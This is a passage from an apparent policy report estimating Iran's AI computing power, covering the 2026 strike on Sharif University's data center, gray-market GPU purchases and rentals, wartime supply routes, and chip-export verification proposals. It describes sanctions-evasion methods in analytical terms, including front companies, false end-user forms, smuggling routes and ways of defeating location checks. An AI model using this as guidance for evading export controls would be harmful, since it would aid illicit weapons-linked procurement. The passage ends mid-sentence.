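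*Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, from the Shia news agency Shafaqna, called the data center the core infrastructure of the national AI platform and said it supported thousands of systems and research projects. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* also linked it to the platform and said it supported other digital services. The second description is more cautious and probably more accurate, since the university's website and other online services stopped working after the strike.

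Foreign journalists confirmed serious damage. An Associated Press team visited the campus that day and reported in *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (Arab Times, 2026) that the strike hit an information and communication technology facility. Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor, told the team that all the university's web services were down. Al Jazeera's correspondent photographed wrecked buildings on April 7. *Universities are not military targets* (Qaiumzadeh and Gordafarid, May 2026) includes an agency photograph whose caption identifies the ruins as Sharif's data center.

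These reports are good evidence that the strike hit the center and that servers there had been in use, but they offer little evidence about its GPUs. None includes an inventory, and a photograph of a collapsed building does not show what was in its server racks.

Reports differ on which other buildings the strike hit. Truthout's *US-Israeli Strikes on Iran's Universities Signal Higher Ed No Longer Off-Limits* (2026) lists the High-Performance Computing Center among the destroyed buildings, separately from the Information and Communication Technology Center. Common Dreams' *Iran Confirms at Least 60 University Students and 10 Professors Killed* (2026) says the computing center was severely damaged and had served more than 3,000 researchers in AI and computer science. Both American outlets strongly opposed the war, and neither gives a source for its description of the computing center. Tajrishy's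 letter mentions only the Information and Communication Technology Center.

### Reasons offered for the attack

Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility for the strike, according to *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, a New York Times report published in The Boston Globe. Israel had acknowledged hitting another university, where it said researchers were developing missiles and chemical weapons. It had also said in general terms that it would attack military facilities inside Iranian academic institutions.

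Tajrishy said the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cited reports that the target may have been advanced computers and AI infrastructure linked to defense research. Computing was the target in both explanations, but they differ on its use. No government has released evidence of the military link.

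Drone research is another possible reason for the attack. A student newsletter at Amirkabir University of Technology reported that parts of the bombed area were used for it. *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* (Ramezani, 2026) reports that the destroyed buildings included the Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drone development. If the institute was the main target, the attackers may have cared little about the data center. But Tajrishy described a direct hit on the technology center, which suggests that they aimed at it too.

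Amirhossein, a student who worked at the center, denied that it had any military connection. He said the staff had been developing data-processing services for universities across the country, according to *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026). Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist at the digital rights group Miaan, told the Times that Sharif probably had both civilian and military roles, as he thought most Iranian institutions did. Neither comment is enough to establish what the center's machines were doing, because a student might not know about every project on a shared computer and Rashidi was speaking about the university as a whole.

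The attackers' choice of target is weak evidence that the center held many GPUs. They may have had good intelligence about its equipment, but they could also have chosen it for its data, its network connections or its military users. They did not need inside information to find it. The Fars news agency accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a former Sharif professor, of leaking the coordinates, but he pointed out that the center was marked on Google Maps.

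### How much computing power the strike destroyed

The data center probably contained at least some GPUs. The platform's creators had described GPU-based infrastructure a year before the strike, before anyone had a reason to exaggerate a wartime loss, and reports after the strike placed the platform in the bombed building. Sharif's computing center also supported machine learning, and training AI models for two years without GPUs would have been very slow.

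The number of GPUs destroyed in the strike is unknown. Amirhossein said that most of the center's equipment was gone, but he did not mention GPUs. University staff had five weeks of war before the strike to move valuable hardware, and they could have carried individual cards out by hand. There are no reports that they did, and the sudden loss of web services suggests that at least the ordinary servers were still in place.

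The loss also depends on where the government installed the GPUs it bought in 1403. If they went into a farm at Sharif, the strike may have destroyed most of them. If the office sent them to Kish or spread them among several universities, or if they were still in boxes, Iran may have kept nearly all of them. The range is wide, from about 2.5 H100 equivalents for one server with eight A100s to about 125 for 50 such servers.

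The number of accelerators is hard to estimate from the size of the building, because a single floor could have held hundreds. A hundred servers with eight H100s each would fit in a few dozen racks. Electricity would be a better guide, because those servers would draw up to a megawatt, not counting cooling. Satellite images from before the war might show whether the center had transformers and cooling equipment for such a load.

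After the strike, officials had new reasons to be vague. Reporting a large loss would strengthen their condemnation of the attack and could also excuse the missing GPU farms. But a detailed inventory would confirm which foreign chips Iran had obtained, and a list of surviving machines might help the attackers choose their next target.

Other computing sites were also at risk. By July, 44 scientific and higher education centers had been damaged, according to an official cited in Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). Isfahan University of Technology, which had disclosed 16 V100s, was attacked twice, but Ramezani says the facility hit there had long been closed to ordinary students, which does not sound like a shared computing center. The Aerospace Research Institute, which had listed an Opteron computer in 2009, was also targeted twice, according to Common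 Dreams. These reports do not establish whether either institution lost computers.

Press TV put the damage at all 44 centers at 33 trillion tomans, or about $1.9 billion. The dollar figure looks far too high because it implies an exchange rate of about 17,000 tomans to the dollar. Simorgh's announced cost implied a rate of about 22,000 in 2021, and the toman has lost most of its value since then. The total also covers everything from laboratories to classrooms, so it is little help in estimating the damage to GPUs.

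Tajrishy wrote in his letter that Sharif would continue to rebuild, but gave no timetable or budget for the data center. Restoring a website and email takes only ordinary servers, which are easy to find in Iran. To replace accelerators, the university or the Vice Presidency would have to go back to foreign suppliers during or soon after a war. It is unclear whether either has done so.

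## Private Iranian companies buying GPUs on the gray market

An Iranian company that wants a GPU can buy one from an importer or a shop, rent one inside Iran, or try to rent one abroad. All of these routes are poorly documented. A newspaper reported in December 2025 that Iranian buyers had paid three times the global price for AI chips. A few rental pages and research papers list the hardware that Iranians use, which is mostly gaming cards, with a few data-center accelerators.

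### Importers, shops and rental firms

A company in Tehran can buy gaming graphics cards through much the same channels as laptops. An importer buys the cards from a wholesaler in a place such as Dubai and ships them to Iran or pays travelers to carry them in. Stalls in the electronics bazaars and online shops then sell them for rials. The company that buys a card never deals with a foreign seller and may not know whether the importer declared it or smuggled it in.

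Accelerators are harder to get because dealers ask who will use them. Anafrashop, a European reseller, must document the end customer, according to its product page *NVIDIA H100 94GB HBM2*. Viperatech, another reseller, requires customers to fill out end-user forms before it quotes prices for AI GPUs or servers. It accepts credit card payments only in dollars or UAE dirhams, which suggests it has customers in the Emirates. An Iranian buyer would need either a front company, like the ones that bought for Iran's central bank, to sign such a form, or a dealer who already owns the card and doesn't ask who will use it.

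Companies can rent GPUs instead of buying them. Iranserver, an Iranian hosting firm, advertises GPU servers for AI in *Buy virtual server and VPS from Iran Server*, but gives no GPU model or price. Amirkabir University rents out H200s, as described earlier.

In *Pricing For Commercial And Business Usage*, the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) in Tehran offers an RTX 3090 gaming card for 85,000 rials an hour, an older RTX 2080 Ti for 60,000 and a GTX 980 Ti for 20,000. The only data-center GPU on the list is the K20X, from 2012, at 30,000 rials.

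The list has no date, but it must be from September 2020 or later because it includes the RTX 3090, which Nvidia released that month. An hour on that card would cost about 38 cents at the exchange rate implied by Simorgh's announced cost in 2021, but only about 4 cents at the August 2026 rate, so the prices are probably several years old.

### The report of a threefold price

*Smart drones and smuggled chips*, published by The National in the UAE in December 2025, reports that Iranian buyers searched gray markets and paid three times the global price for GPUs. The article doesn't include the chip model, seller or purchase date, and it gives no source for the figure. The buyers could have been companies, universities or the government.

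Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial uses of AI, told the newspaper that Iranian developers "end up relying on smuggled chips and second-tier solutions." His statement supports the claim that a gray market exists, but he did not mention a price.

Gaming cards seem unlikely to sell for three times the normal price for long. If a card that cost $2,000 in Dubai sold for $6,000 in Tehran, a traveler with two of them in a suitcase would make $8,000 before expenses. Other travelers would soon do the same, and the competition would push the price down. Accelerators could keep a high premium for longer, because few dealers will sell one without paperwork and few people in Iran can test whether a used one works. A single urgent purchase could also cost three times the normal price without being typical.

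The threefold figure is plausible for some purchases but unconfirmed as an average. A much better test would use a dated Iranian listing for a named model, converted at that day's free-market exchange rate. IPM's list won't work because it is undated and covers rentals, and Iranserver's page gives no GPU price.

### An H100 at three times the price

Supermicro's online store lists an 80-gigabyte plug-in H100 at an "original price" of $27,295.40. The listing is undated, and the card is out of stock and marked as reduced, so this is only a reference price. At three times that price, an Iranian company would pay about $82,000, or nearly $55,000 more. Sanctions might explain only part of the difference.

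The exchange rate affects what the company pays in rials, but not a premium measured in dollars. In May 2025, *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) valued six trillion rials at $7.2 million, or about 833,000 rials to the dollar. An $82,000 card would then have cost about 68 billion rials. On August 24, 2026, the dollar rose above two million rials, according to *Iran's bazaar merchants squeezed as rial hits record low* (Vujanovic, 2026). At the same dollar price, the card would have cost about 164 billion rials, 2.4 times as much as 15 months earlier. A shopkeeper may also charge extra in case the rial falls again before the next order.

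Import duty raises the price of a card only if the importer declares the card. A smuggler avoids the duty but has to charge for the risk of losing the goods, so a buyer might pay a similar amount either way. If the sanctions ended, the duty would remain but the extra charge for risk would not.

The worldwide chip shortage has also raised prices, mostly since The National published its figure. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with an official price of $2,000, cost $7,000 to $9,000 in the United States by September 15, 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Some sellers asked for as much as $9,500, according to *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* in Tom's Hardware. American buyers, who faced no sanctions, were thus paying about four times the official price.

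Prices in Asia rose less sharply for some other gaming cards. TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* reports that in July 2026 the manufacturer MSI raised the price of two versions of the RTX 5080 from 9,999 yuan to 11,999 yuan, or about $1,770. The Iranian technology site Digiato reported in June 2026 that AMD was likely to raise prices for its RX 9000 gaming cards by 10 to 15 percent because of the memory shortage.

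Because of the shortage, "global price" could mean either the official price or the current market price abroad. An Iranian who paid $6,000 for an RTX 5090 in September 2026 would have paid three times the official price, but less than most American buyers. Comparing Iranian prices with current prices abroad accounts for the shortage, so any remaining premium is specific to Iran.

The H100 buyer's premium over Supermicro's listed price can be roughly divided among the GPU shortage, import duty and sanctions. If the shortage raised the price abroad by 40 percent, the increase in H100 rental prices that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026, the card would cost about $38,200. A 10 percent duty, a figure made up for this example, would bring it to about $42,000. The remaining $40,000 would be the cost of sanctions, including the smuggler's profit, the front company and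 the difficulty of paying. In this example, sanctions nearly double the price, and the buyer pays three times the listed price overall.

An Iranian buyer with $82,000 might get more computing power on China's black market. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of Nvidia A100 servers had roughly tripled since late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan, or $82,000. A server with the usual eight A100s has about 2.5 times the computing power of one H100. But the buyer would have to ship a heavy machine to Iran and accept the risk that some of its GPUs were nearly worn out.

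### Repair, networking and software support

Because Nvidia does not support diverted systems, an Iranian owner has to rely on independent technicians. PUKmedia's 2025 article *China Sees Boom in Nvidia AI Chip Repair Business* describes workshops in China that repair A100s and H100s. The GPUs typically need repair after two to five years, depending on use. One workshop in Shenzhen charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, and another charged about 10 percent of the original retail price.

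Those prices are modest compared with $82,000, but an Iranian owner would have to get the card to Shenzhen and back under the embargo. A local technician can replace a fan, but replacing the memory stacks next to the processor takes special equipment and spare parts, which often come from other broken cards. A careful buyer would therefore keep a spare card, which considerably raises the cost of a small system. A company with four cards in use and one in reserve, for example, pays for 25 percent more hardware than it uses.

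Plug-in GPUs in one server can share small jobs, but training a large model on several servers also requires fast network cards, switches and cables that work together. A buyer who collects GPUs one at a time may find a matching switch harder to get than another GPU. The American network equipment in the enforcement cases described earlier was for banking and security, and nothing indicates that it could connect GPUs fast enough for training.

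Nvidia's basic software is less of an obstacle. The drivers and the CUDA programming tools are free to download, and copies work without contacting Nvidia. The plug-in H100 comes with a subscription to Nvidia's enterprise software, but the owner has to register the card to use it. An Iranian company would have good reason not to register, since the serial number could reveal who first bought the card. Without the subscription, its engineers would have to solve problems using public forums and trial and error.

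Electricity is another problem. Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, told The National that Iran lacks the stable power supply and cooling that large data centers need. A small company can protect a few cards with batteries or a generator, but if the power still fails during training, it loses the work done since the last save.

### Hardware named in research papers

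Researchers often state which GPUs they used so that others can repeat their work. The best example with a clear link to a private Iranian organization is *Persian-Phi* (Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran taught Persian to a small English model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers used two RTX 3090 gaming cards for about 12 days and thanked the Part AI Research Center, an Iranian developer of language models, for providing the GPUs.

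The team changed only about 8 percent of the model's parameters, which saved memory and computation. The cards processed about 5,000 tokens a second, so the 4.7 billion tokens of the main training stage would take about 11 days, which is close to the stated time. One H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could do the same work in two or three days.

Akhlaghi and colleagues also wrote that they had only these two cards, and only for a short time, so they could not do a second training run to test whether their "warm-up" stage, which used simple bilingual stories, had improved the result. Their account is better evidence of scarcity than the small number of GPUs alone, because researchers in rich countries also use one or two cards when a project needs no more. But it doesn't show how many GPUs Part owns, and the company may have kept better ones for its own models.

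Other work on Persian names both gaming cards and accelerators:

| Work | Task | GPUs named | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persian-Phi* | Adapting a language model | Two RTX 3090s | 0.14 |
| *FaBERT* | Training a small text-analysis model | One A100 | 0.32 |
| *Yalda-Embedding* | Preparing data for a search model | One P100 | 0.02 |
| *PerCul* | Testing language models | One RTX 3090 | 0.07 |
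| *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models* | Testing language models | A100s | 0.32 each |

*FaBERT* (2024) trained a model on Persian blogs for 400 hours on a 40 GB A100. Three of its researchers are listed at Tehran universities in a later paper, *FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi et al., 2025). Someone in Tehran therefore probably ran the training, but the A100 could have been in a foreign data center or at a colleague's university abroad.

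The other three works are weaker evidence, because people outside Iran also study Persian. *PerCul* (2025) used an RTX 3090 to run models that no online service offered, and used online services for the rest. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports using A100s but doesn't say how many.

*Yalda-Embedding* (2026) reports about 250 hours of data preparation on a single P100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2016. The model was then trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which nearly all users reach through Google's data centers. Google's data-science site Kaggle has offered both P100s and TPUs for free, so the team may have paid nothing for them. If any of this work took place in Iran, it is an example of remote access and does not add to the number of chips in the country.

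Papers show only the minimum hardware a group had access to, and companies that train models for customers rarely publish such details. Still, the papers are consistent with Recorded Future (2025), which describes Iran as lacking a flourishing private AI sector. A company with hundreds of accelerators would probably have left more public evidence by now, such as a large Persian model or a public cloud service that named its GPUs.

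### Renting foreign GPUs through intermediaries

Amazon, Google and Microsoft block Iranian customers from their cloud services, according to The National. An intermediary can hide a customer's location from a foreign data center by opening an account in its own name and reselling access to Iranians. Customers pay the intermediary in rials, so they don't need a foreign bank card.

Iranserver does something like this with ordinary servers, selling virtual servers in the data centers of OVH, a French company, and Hetzner, a German one. It also offers whole machines in Germany, France, Canada and the United States on its page *Buy Iran’s and Europe’s dedicated servers*. The pages don't mention GPUs in any of these foreign locations, and Iranserver doesn't specify where its own GPU servers are. But the pages show that Iranian customers can pay for foreign computers, which is most of what they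 would need to rent foreign GPUs.

Chinese companies have used remote rental on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat bought 32 racks with 2,304 Nvidia GPUs for about $100 million, and a Chinese startup rented them. An Iranian company could not easily arrange a contract of that size without attracting attention, but an account renting a few GPUs by the hour would not stand out. The November 2026 US rule on remote access also applies only to much larger quantities.

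Renting is also far cheaper than buying at triple the price. Renting an H100 cost $2.82 an hour in March 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis index. At that rate, $82,000 would pay for more than three years of continuous use, or about 20 months if an intermediary doubled the price. The main training stage of *Persian-Phi* would cost roughly $200 on one rented H100, before the intermediary's fee.

Projects of this size use little enough data to transfer over the internet. The prepared dataset for *Yalda-Embedding* takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could upload in about four hours. A company could train a model abroad, download it and run it on a gaming card in Tehran.

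Renting chips remotely is a poor substitute for owning them when a service has to run without interruption. The Iranian government has repeatedly cut the country off from the global internet, including during the June 2025 war, and a foreign provider can close an account as soon as it discovers the real customer. A North Carolina software company did this to the central bank's supplier in 2020. Banks, hospitals and military contractors also have reason to keep their data off foreign machines. A few overpriced cards in their own building may be more useful to them than a large cluster abroad.

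## Supply routes since the 2026 war

For years, Iranian importers bought more foreign goods through the United Arab Emirates (UAE) than through any other country. After the war began on February 28, 2026, Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE, and in August the UAE announced a halt to all trade with Iran. Iranian buyers have since relied more on shipping across the Caspian Sea and on direct flights from China. The evidence on these routes covers food, missile chemicals, drone parts and other military hardware, but not AI accelerators.

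### The UAE as a re-export hub

In 2024 the UAE supplied 30.6 percent of Iran's imports, worth about $21 billion, according to World Trade Organization figures in AFP's *What's behind the UAE's decision to cut Iran trade ties?* (2026). Emirati statistics cited in CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* show that 95 percent of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran that year were re-exports of goods from other countries, including phones and meat. The available data do not show which countries the goods came from.

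Part of the reason was that Dubai's port of Jebel Ali is a short voyage from Bandar Abbas. The Maritime Executive's *UAE Suspends Trade With Iran Following Antiship Missile Strike* describes the port as a hub for container freight to and from Iran. Emirati policy also helped, because the authorities respected UN sanctions but usually declined to enforce US or EU sanctions. A Dubai trader who sent American laptops to Tehran therefore faced little legal risk in the UAE.

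The UAE also has dozens of free zones, business districts with their own company registries and light supervision. According to the Washington research group C4ADS (2025), the Iranian arms trader Sahara Thunder and the Russian drone factory Alabuga used a UAE company for parts of their partnership, which left less evidence of direct contact between them.

Several hundred thousand Iranians live in Dubai, and many own or work for trading firms. When the United States tightened sanctions in 2012, Dubai's leaders persuaded the federal government in Abu Dhabi to let trade with Iran continue, Mehran Haghirian of the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation said in AFP's *Iran's economic ties to Dubai hard to break despite war* (2026). The companies that bought American equipment for Iran's central bank operated under these conditions.

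### An antenna's journey from Shanghai to Bandar Abbas

The best-documented recent shipment through the UAE was a satellite antenna for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It involved no AI chips. Johnson, Cook and Sevastopulo (2026), in *Iran's Guards Used UAE Company to Buy Military Satellite Equipment*, reconstructed the journey for the Financial Times from leaked contracts, shipping records and satellite images:

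1. An Iranian telecommunications company, Ertebatat Faragostar Kish (EFK), bought the 4.5-meter Chinese antenna through Telesun, a company in the emirate of Ras al Khaimah. EFK was working for Saman Industrial Group, which the United States had sanctioned in 2023 as a front for the Guards' missile and drone researchers.
2. A Chinese container ship brought the antenna from Shanghai to Jebel Ali, arriving on August 28, 2025.
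3. The container stayed in the port for almost three months.
4. An Iranian ship, the Rama III, called at the same quay on November 23 and left the next day. Its signals put it off the coast of Oman, but a satellite image from November 25 showed that it was not there.
5. On November 29, a ship of the same size, color and shape was in port at Bandar Abbas.

The shipment weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and filled six cases. Its papers were fairly accurate, describing the goods as "antenna and accessories" and listing Bandar Abbas as the destination. The buyers used EFK, which was under no Western sanctions, to hide the Guards' involvement, and the ship's voyage was also concealed. The last step is less certain because satellite images can't show what is inside a container.

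The manufacturer was Chinese, so nobody had to deceive an American supplier. To get Nvidia servers from an authorized seller, Telesun would also have had to name a false end user, but the servers could then have followed the same route.

### The UAE's break with Iran

Between February and May 2026, Iran launched more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other country, including Israel. According to CSIS, the UAE responded by closing its Tehran embassy on March 1 and reportedly canceling Iranian residents' visas, and it considered freezing billions of dollars in Iranian assets. It also shut schools and hospitals linked to the Iranian state.

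It is unclear how many Iranian-owned trading companies closed. Losing visas could be nearly as damaging as closure, because a front company needs someone in the country to run its bank account, sign its forms and receive its deliveries.

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in June, and later that month an Iranian trade official said that trade with the UAE had resumed. Iran then stepped up its attacks on Emirati tankers. On August 18, the UAE's foreign ministry said it had halted all trade, commercial exchanges and financial transactions with Iran "until further notice," according to Al Bawaba's *UAE suspends trade and financial transactions with Iran* (2026). The halt was still in force in mid-September, and the UAE does not appear to have lifted it by early December.

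In September, a Dubai wholesaler told AFP that traders could no longer export from the Emirates but could still import certain Iranian goods. Some of these goods came through Omani ports, and saffron arrived by air from the Iranian city of Mashhad. These shipments leave Iran, so they don't help a GPU buyer there. But if passengers can also fly from Dubai to Iran, they can carry a few cards in their luggage.

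The banking restrictions also have gaps. The United States sanctioned the director of the Dubai branch of Iran's Bank Melli in late August, but the branch was still serving customers weeks later. Max Meizlish, a former US sanctions official, told AFP that billions of dollars of Iranian oil money move through the UAE via shell companies based in China and Hong Kong. A ban on direct transactions with Iran may not cover those payments.

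Iran's own ports were another obstacle. CSIS reported that sunken warships were obstructing the harbor at the Bandar Abbas naval base and that attacks had destroyed much of the main quay at the Bushehr base. It expected wrecks to keep several major ports from working normally, and a US naval blockade further restricted shipping. The ports still handle some cargo. In mid-September they held 4.6 million tons of wheat, rice and other essential goods, and officials were clearing most of them for entry, according to Trend's *Iran's ports hold 4.6 million tons of essential goods awaiting clearance* (2026).

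### Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China

In an analysis published before the August suspension, CSIS doubted that the UAE route would last. It expected Iran to reroute goods through Pakistan and the Caspian Sea and to buy more directly from China. The evidence since then is strongest for China and weakest for Pakistan.

| Route | Advantage for Iran | Reports since the war began | Goods covered |
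|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A land border far from the Gulf's shipping lanes | Pakistan reportedly authorized re-exports in April; volume unclear | Not specified |
| Caspian Sea | Out of the US Navy's reach | Iran reports a 76 percent rise in imports | General cargo |
| Direct from China | Large supply and air links | About 1,300 air shipments from January to June | Drone and missile parts |

By April 25, Pakistan had reportedly opened its ports and roads to re-exports bound for Iran. CSIS suggests watching for unusual increases in other countries' exports to Pakistan, especially of goods with little local demand. *Iran's hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware past the US*, a Reuters investigation by Finch, Michael and colleagues (2026), found that military cargo had entered Iran by land as well as by sea and air. But Iran has seven land neighbors, so this does little to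 confirm the Pakistani route.

CSIS notes that the Caspian states of Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan have few resources to check who will end up using the goods that pass through them. Its forecast is hard to reconcile with its own damage report, which says that strikes on the Caspian port of Bandar Anzali had effectively shut down a supply line from Russia. Traffic seems to have recovered by November. Press TV's *Iran's imports via northern sea borders surge 76% as trade routes shift* (2026) reports the increase and cites the roads minister's claim that over 85 percent of the southern ports' cargo had moved to other corridors without disrupting supplies.

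The Caspian ports can't have taken most of that cargo. A 76 percent increase there could replace 85 percent of the southern traffic only if the Caspian ports had been busier than the southern ports before the war, but Bandar Abbas alone handled far more than they did. If the minister's figure is right, most of the diverted cargo must have gone overland. The state broadcaster also has an interest in showing that the blockade has failed.

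Iranian customs records show that China sent about 1,300 air shipments of parts suitable for drones and missiles to Iran's Defense Ministry in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. That is about seven a day, though the count includes two months before the war and a "shipment" could be one small box. The goods included GPS devices and motors. The Iranian airline Mahan Air increased its flights between China and Iran nearly sevenfold after the war began.

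Finch and colleagues add that Iranian military agencies have imported at least $2 billion of hardware, explosives and trucks since January 2025, much of it recorded as coming from China, Russia and Germany. More than a year of that period came before the war, so the total is weak evidence of how trade has shifted, but it does show that the Iranian state could still pay for large foreign purchases.

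### Turkey

Turkey was already an important supplier before the war, and Turkish companies can generally buy accelerators without a US license. The best recent evidence of how a Turkish network survives sanctions comes from Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions risk, and concerns missile chemicals rather than chips.

In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Vahid Qayumi, an Iranian businessman whom it accused of helping to obtain ingredients for missile propellant. Two weeks later, Vahid transferred a Turkish import-export company, Agri Best, to Pouria Qayumi. The same day, Pouria transferred a Turkish logistics company to Vahid.

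Giving up Agri Best could have taken the company outside the Treasury's half-ownership rule. The logistics company may have come under the rule when Vahid acquired it, but an exporter who checked only company names against the blacklist would not have noticed. In January an Agri Best agent was still advertising caustic soda, which manufacturers can use to make propellant.

Kharon found that nearly a dozen other companies in the network still appeared to be operating. Greg Gatjanis, a former Treasury official, said, "Cut one node, and the network routes around it." In February, an Iranian company chaired by Vahid Qayumi received cotton fiber, a raw material for propellant, at the Caspian port of Amirabad. The war began on the last day of that month, so the network was probably using the Caspian before other importers had to.

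Trade data also suggest that Iran gets hidden supplies through Turkey. Iran reports importing far more computer-controlled machine tools and controllers from Turkey than Turkey reports exporting to Iran. Countries' figures rarely match exactly, but CSIS thinks Turkish intermediaries may be arranging sales of machines that ship from elsewhere.

The Vice Presidency for Science and Technology, the Iranian office that said it had bought GPUs, has set up a network of trade offices in Turkey, China, Russia and Kenya, according to a 2025 Kharon investigation. The offices officially promote Iranian exports, but the business manager of the Russian office also ran a Tehran trading company that offered to "supply, clear, and deliver" electronic parts from different countries. Such offices would be convenient for finding GPU sellers, though there is no evidence that the Vice Presidency used them for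 that.

### What the new routes mean for accelerators

No public shipping record shows how accelerators have reached Iran since the war began, so their likely routes have to be inferred from their weight and price. Without packaging, thirteen Nvidia DGX H100 servers weigh about as much as the antenna shipment. They contain 104 H100s and would cost several million dollars. A cargo plane could easily carry them, with about four servers on each pallet.

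Missile chemicals are much harder to move than AI chips. In late 2025, two members of Congress asked for an investigation into 2,000 tons of a propellant ingredient that Chinese companies had reportedly shipped to Iran on 10 to 12 vessels, according to Iran International. DGX servers of the same total weight would contain more than 100,000 H100s. A blockade that stops large ships therefore seriously disrupts missile production but has little effect on data centers, as long as cargo planes can land.

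Accelerators are also very hard to detect in trade statistics because the volume is so small. At an assumed $300,000 each, 100 eight-GPU servers would cost $30 million, about 0.14 percent of the value of Iran's imports from the UAE in 2024. The trade data that CSIS recommends monitoring could therefore reveal a shift in machine tools or engines but miss GPUs entirely.

Losing Dubai's sellers probably hurts Iranian accelerator buyers more than losing its port. A buyer can find another shipping route in days, but a new front company in Turkey or Malaysia needs time to look credible enough for someone to sell it servers worth millions. Chinese gray-market dealers vet customers less closely, so the war has probably made Iran's buyers more dependent on them.

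Payment is harder too. A currency exchange owned by Qayumi advertised offices and proxy firms in the UAE, Qatar and Oman as recently as June, and sanctioned networks sometimes settle debts by swapping shipments of equal value. Such swaps may suit companies that trade fruit and chemicals, but a GPU dealer in Shenzhen has little reason to accept them when it can easily find customers who pay in yuan.

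Iran also has less foreign currency to spend because its main oil customer is buying less (Gnana 2026, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*). The government can still afford a few million dollars for servers if it puts them ahead of missiles and food. Private companies are likely to suffer more because they earn rials.

### Proposed countermeasures

CSIS recommends that the European Union extend two of its Russia measures to Iran. Since December 2023, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts. The EU can also ban sales of particular goods to a country that passes them on to Russia. It first used this power in April 2026, when it banned sales of certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan.

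European governments have long argued that US controls on goods already abroad violate international law, so they may be reluctant to adopt similar rules. CSIS acknowledges that such controls are hard to enforce and can strain alliances, provoke retaliation and burden companies, but it considers narrow measures worthwhile.

A no-re-export clause would add little for accelerators, because US law already bans re-exporting them to Iran and a front company willing to sign a false end-user certificate would also sign the clause. The clause would be more useful for European and Japanese machine-tool parts that US rules may not cover.

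Location checks don't depend on the buyer's honesty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server were in Dubai, such a reply would rule out Tehran but not southern Iran. Ruling out Bandar Abbas would require a reply within about two milliseconds.

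Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is working on a version for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

The method works only once a chip is running and connected to a network, so it would not have detected servers sitting in a container at Jebel Ali for three months. Smugglers could also use very fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the timing servers. An Iranian owner could keep the chip offline. If the US government had a register of owners, investigators could still use the missing reply to identify the last known buyer.

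Physical checks can cover offline chips, but they cost more and a determined smuggler can fake the evidence. In a case involving China, US prosecutors say three men linked to Supermicro showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty GPUs, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security struggles to carry out its existing checks.

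These checks would do little to stop dealers in China from selling Iran the accelerators they already hold. Older chips would need a software update to respond to location requests, and a dealer planning to sell them to Iran would have no reason to install it.

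## How much AI computing power Iran may have

Iran probably has a few hundred H100-equivalents, but the public evidence is consistent with anything from about 30 to about 2,000. Nobody appears to have published an estimate. This one is based on announced budgets, a few machines that Iranian institutions have described, and guesses about buyers who disclose nothing. The figures below include data-center accelerators inside Iran and a few gaming cards that serve the same purpose, but not foreign machines that Iranians rent or the small modules in drones.

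### Why there is no published total

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives GPU counts for named clusters around the world up to October 1, 2026, and none of them is in Iran. Size alone doesn't explain this, since one Australian entry has just 16 A100s. Iran's absence is weak evidence that it has few chips, because the index relies on operators' announcements, company filings and the TOP500 ranking, and includes no estimates where an operator gives no number. Amirkabir and the Vice Presidency for Science and Technology have never given a GPU count. Isfahan has, but its V100s are older than any generation on the list.

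Analysts can estimate a country's AI computing power without a list of its clusters. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate for China that adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. It then checks the total against an estimate of how much computing China's AI companies need.

Most of these inputs are missing for Iran, which has no legal shipments to count and no production of its own. The government's Sahand project aims to produce extremely pure silicon wafers, according to Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), which identified a two-million-square-foot facility under construction near a silica plant. Wafers are the blank disks on which a factory makes chips, so a finished Sahand plant would still not produce GPUs.

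### What the AI budget could buy

Reports of Iran's AI budget conflict. Recorded Future collects several figures:

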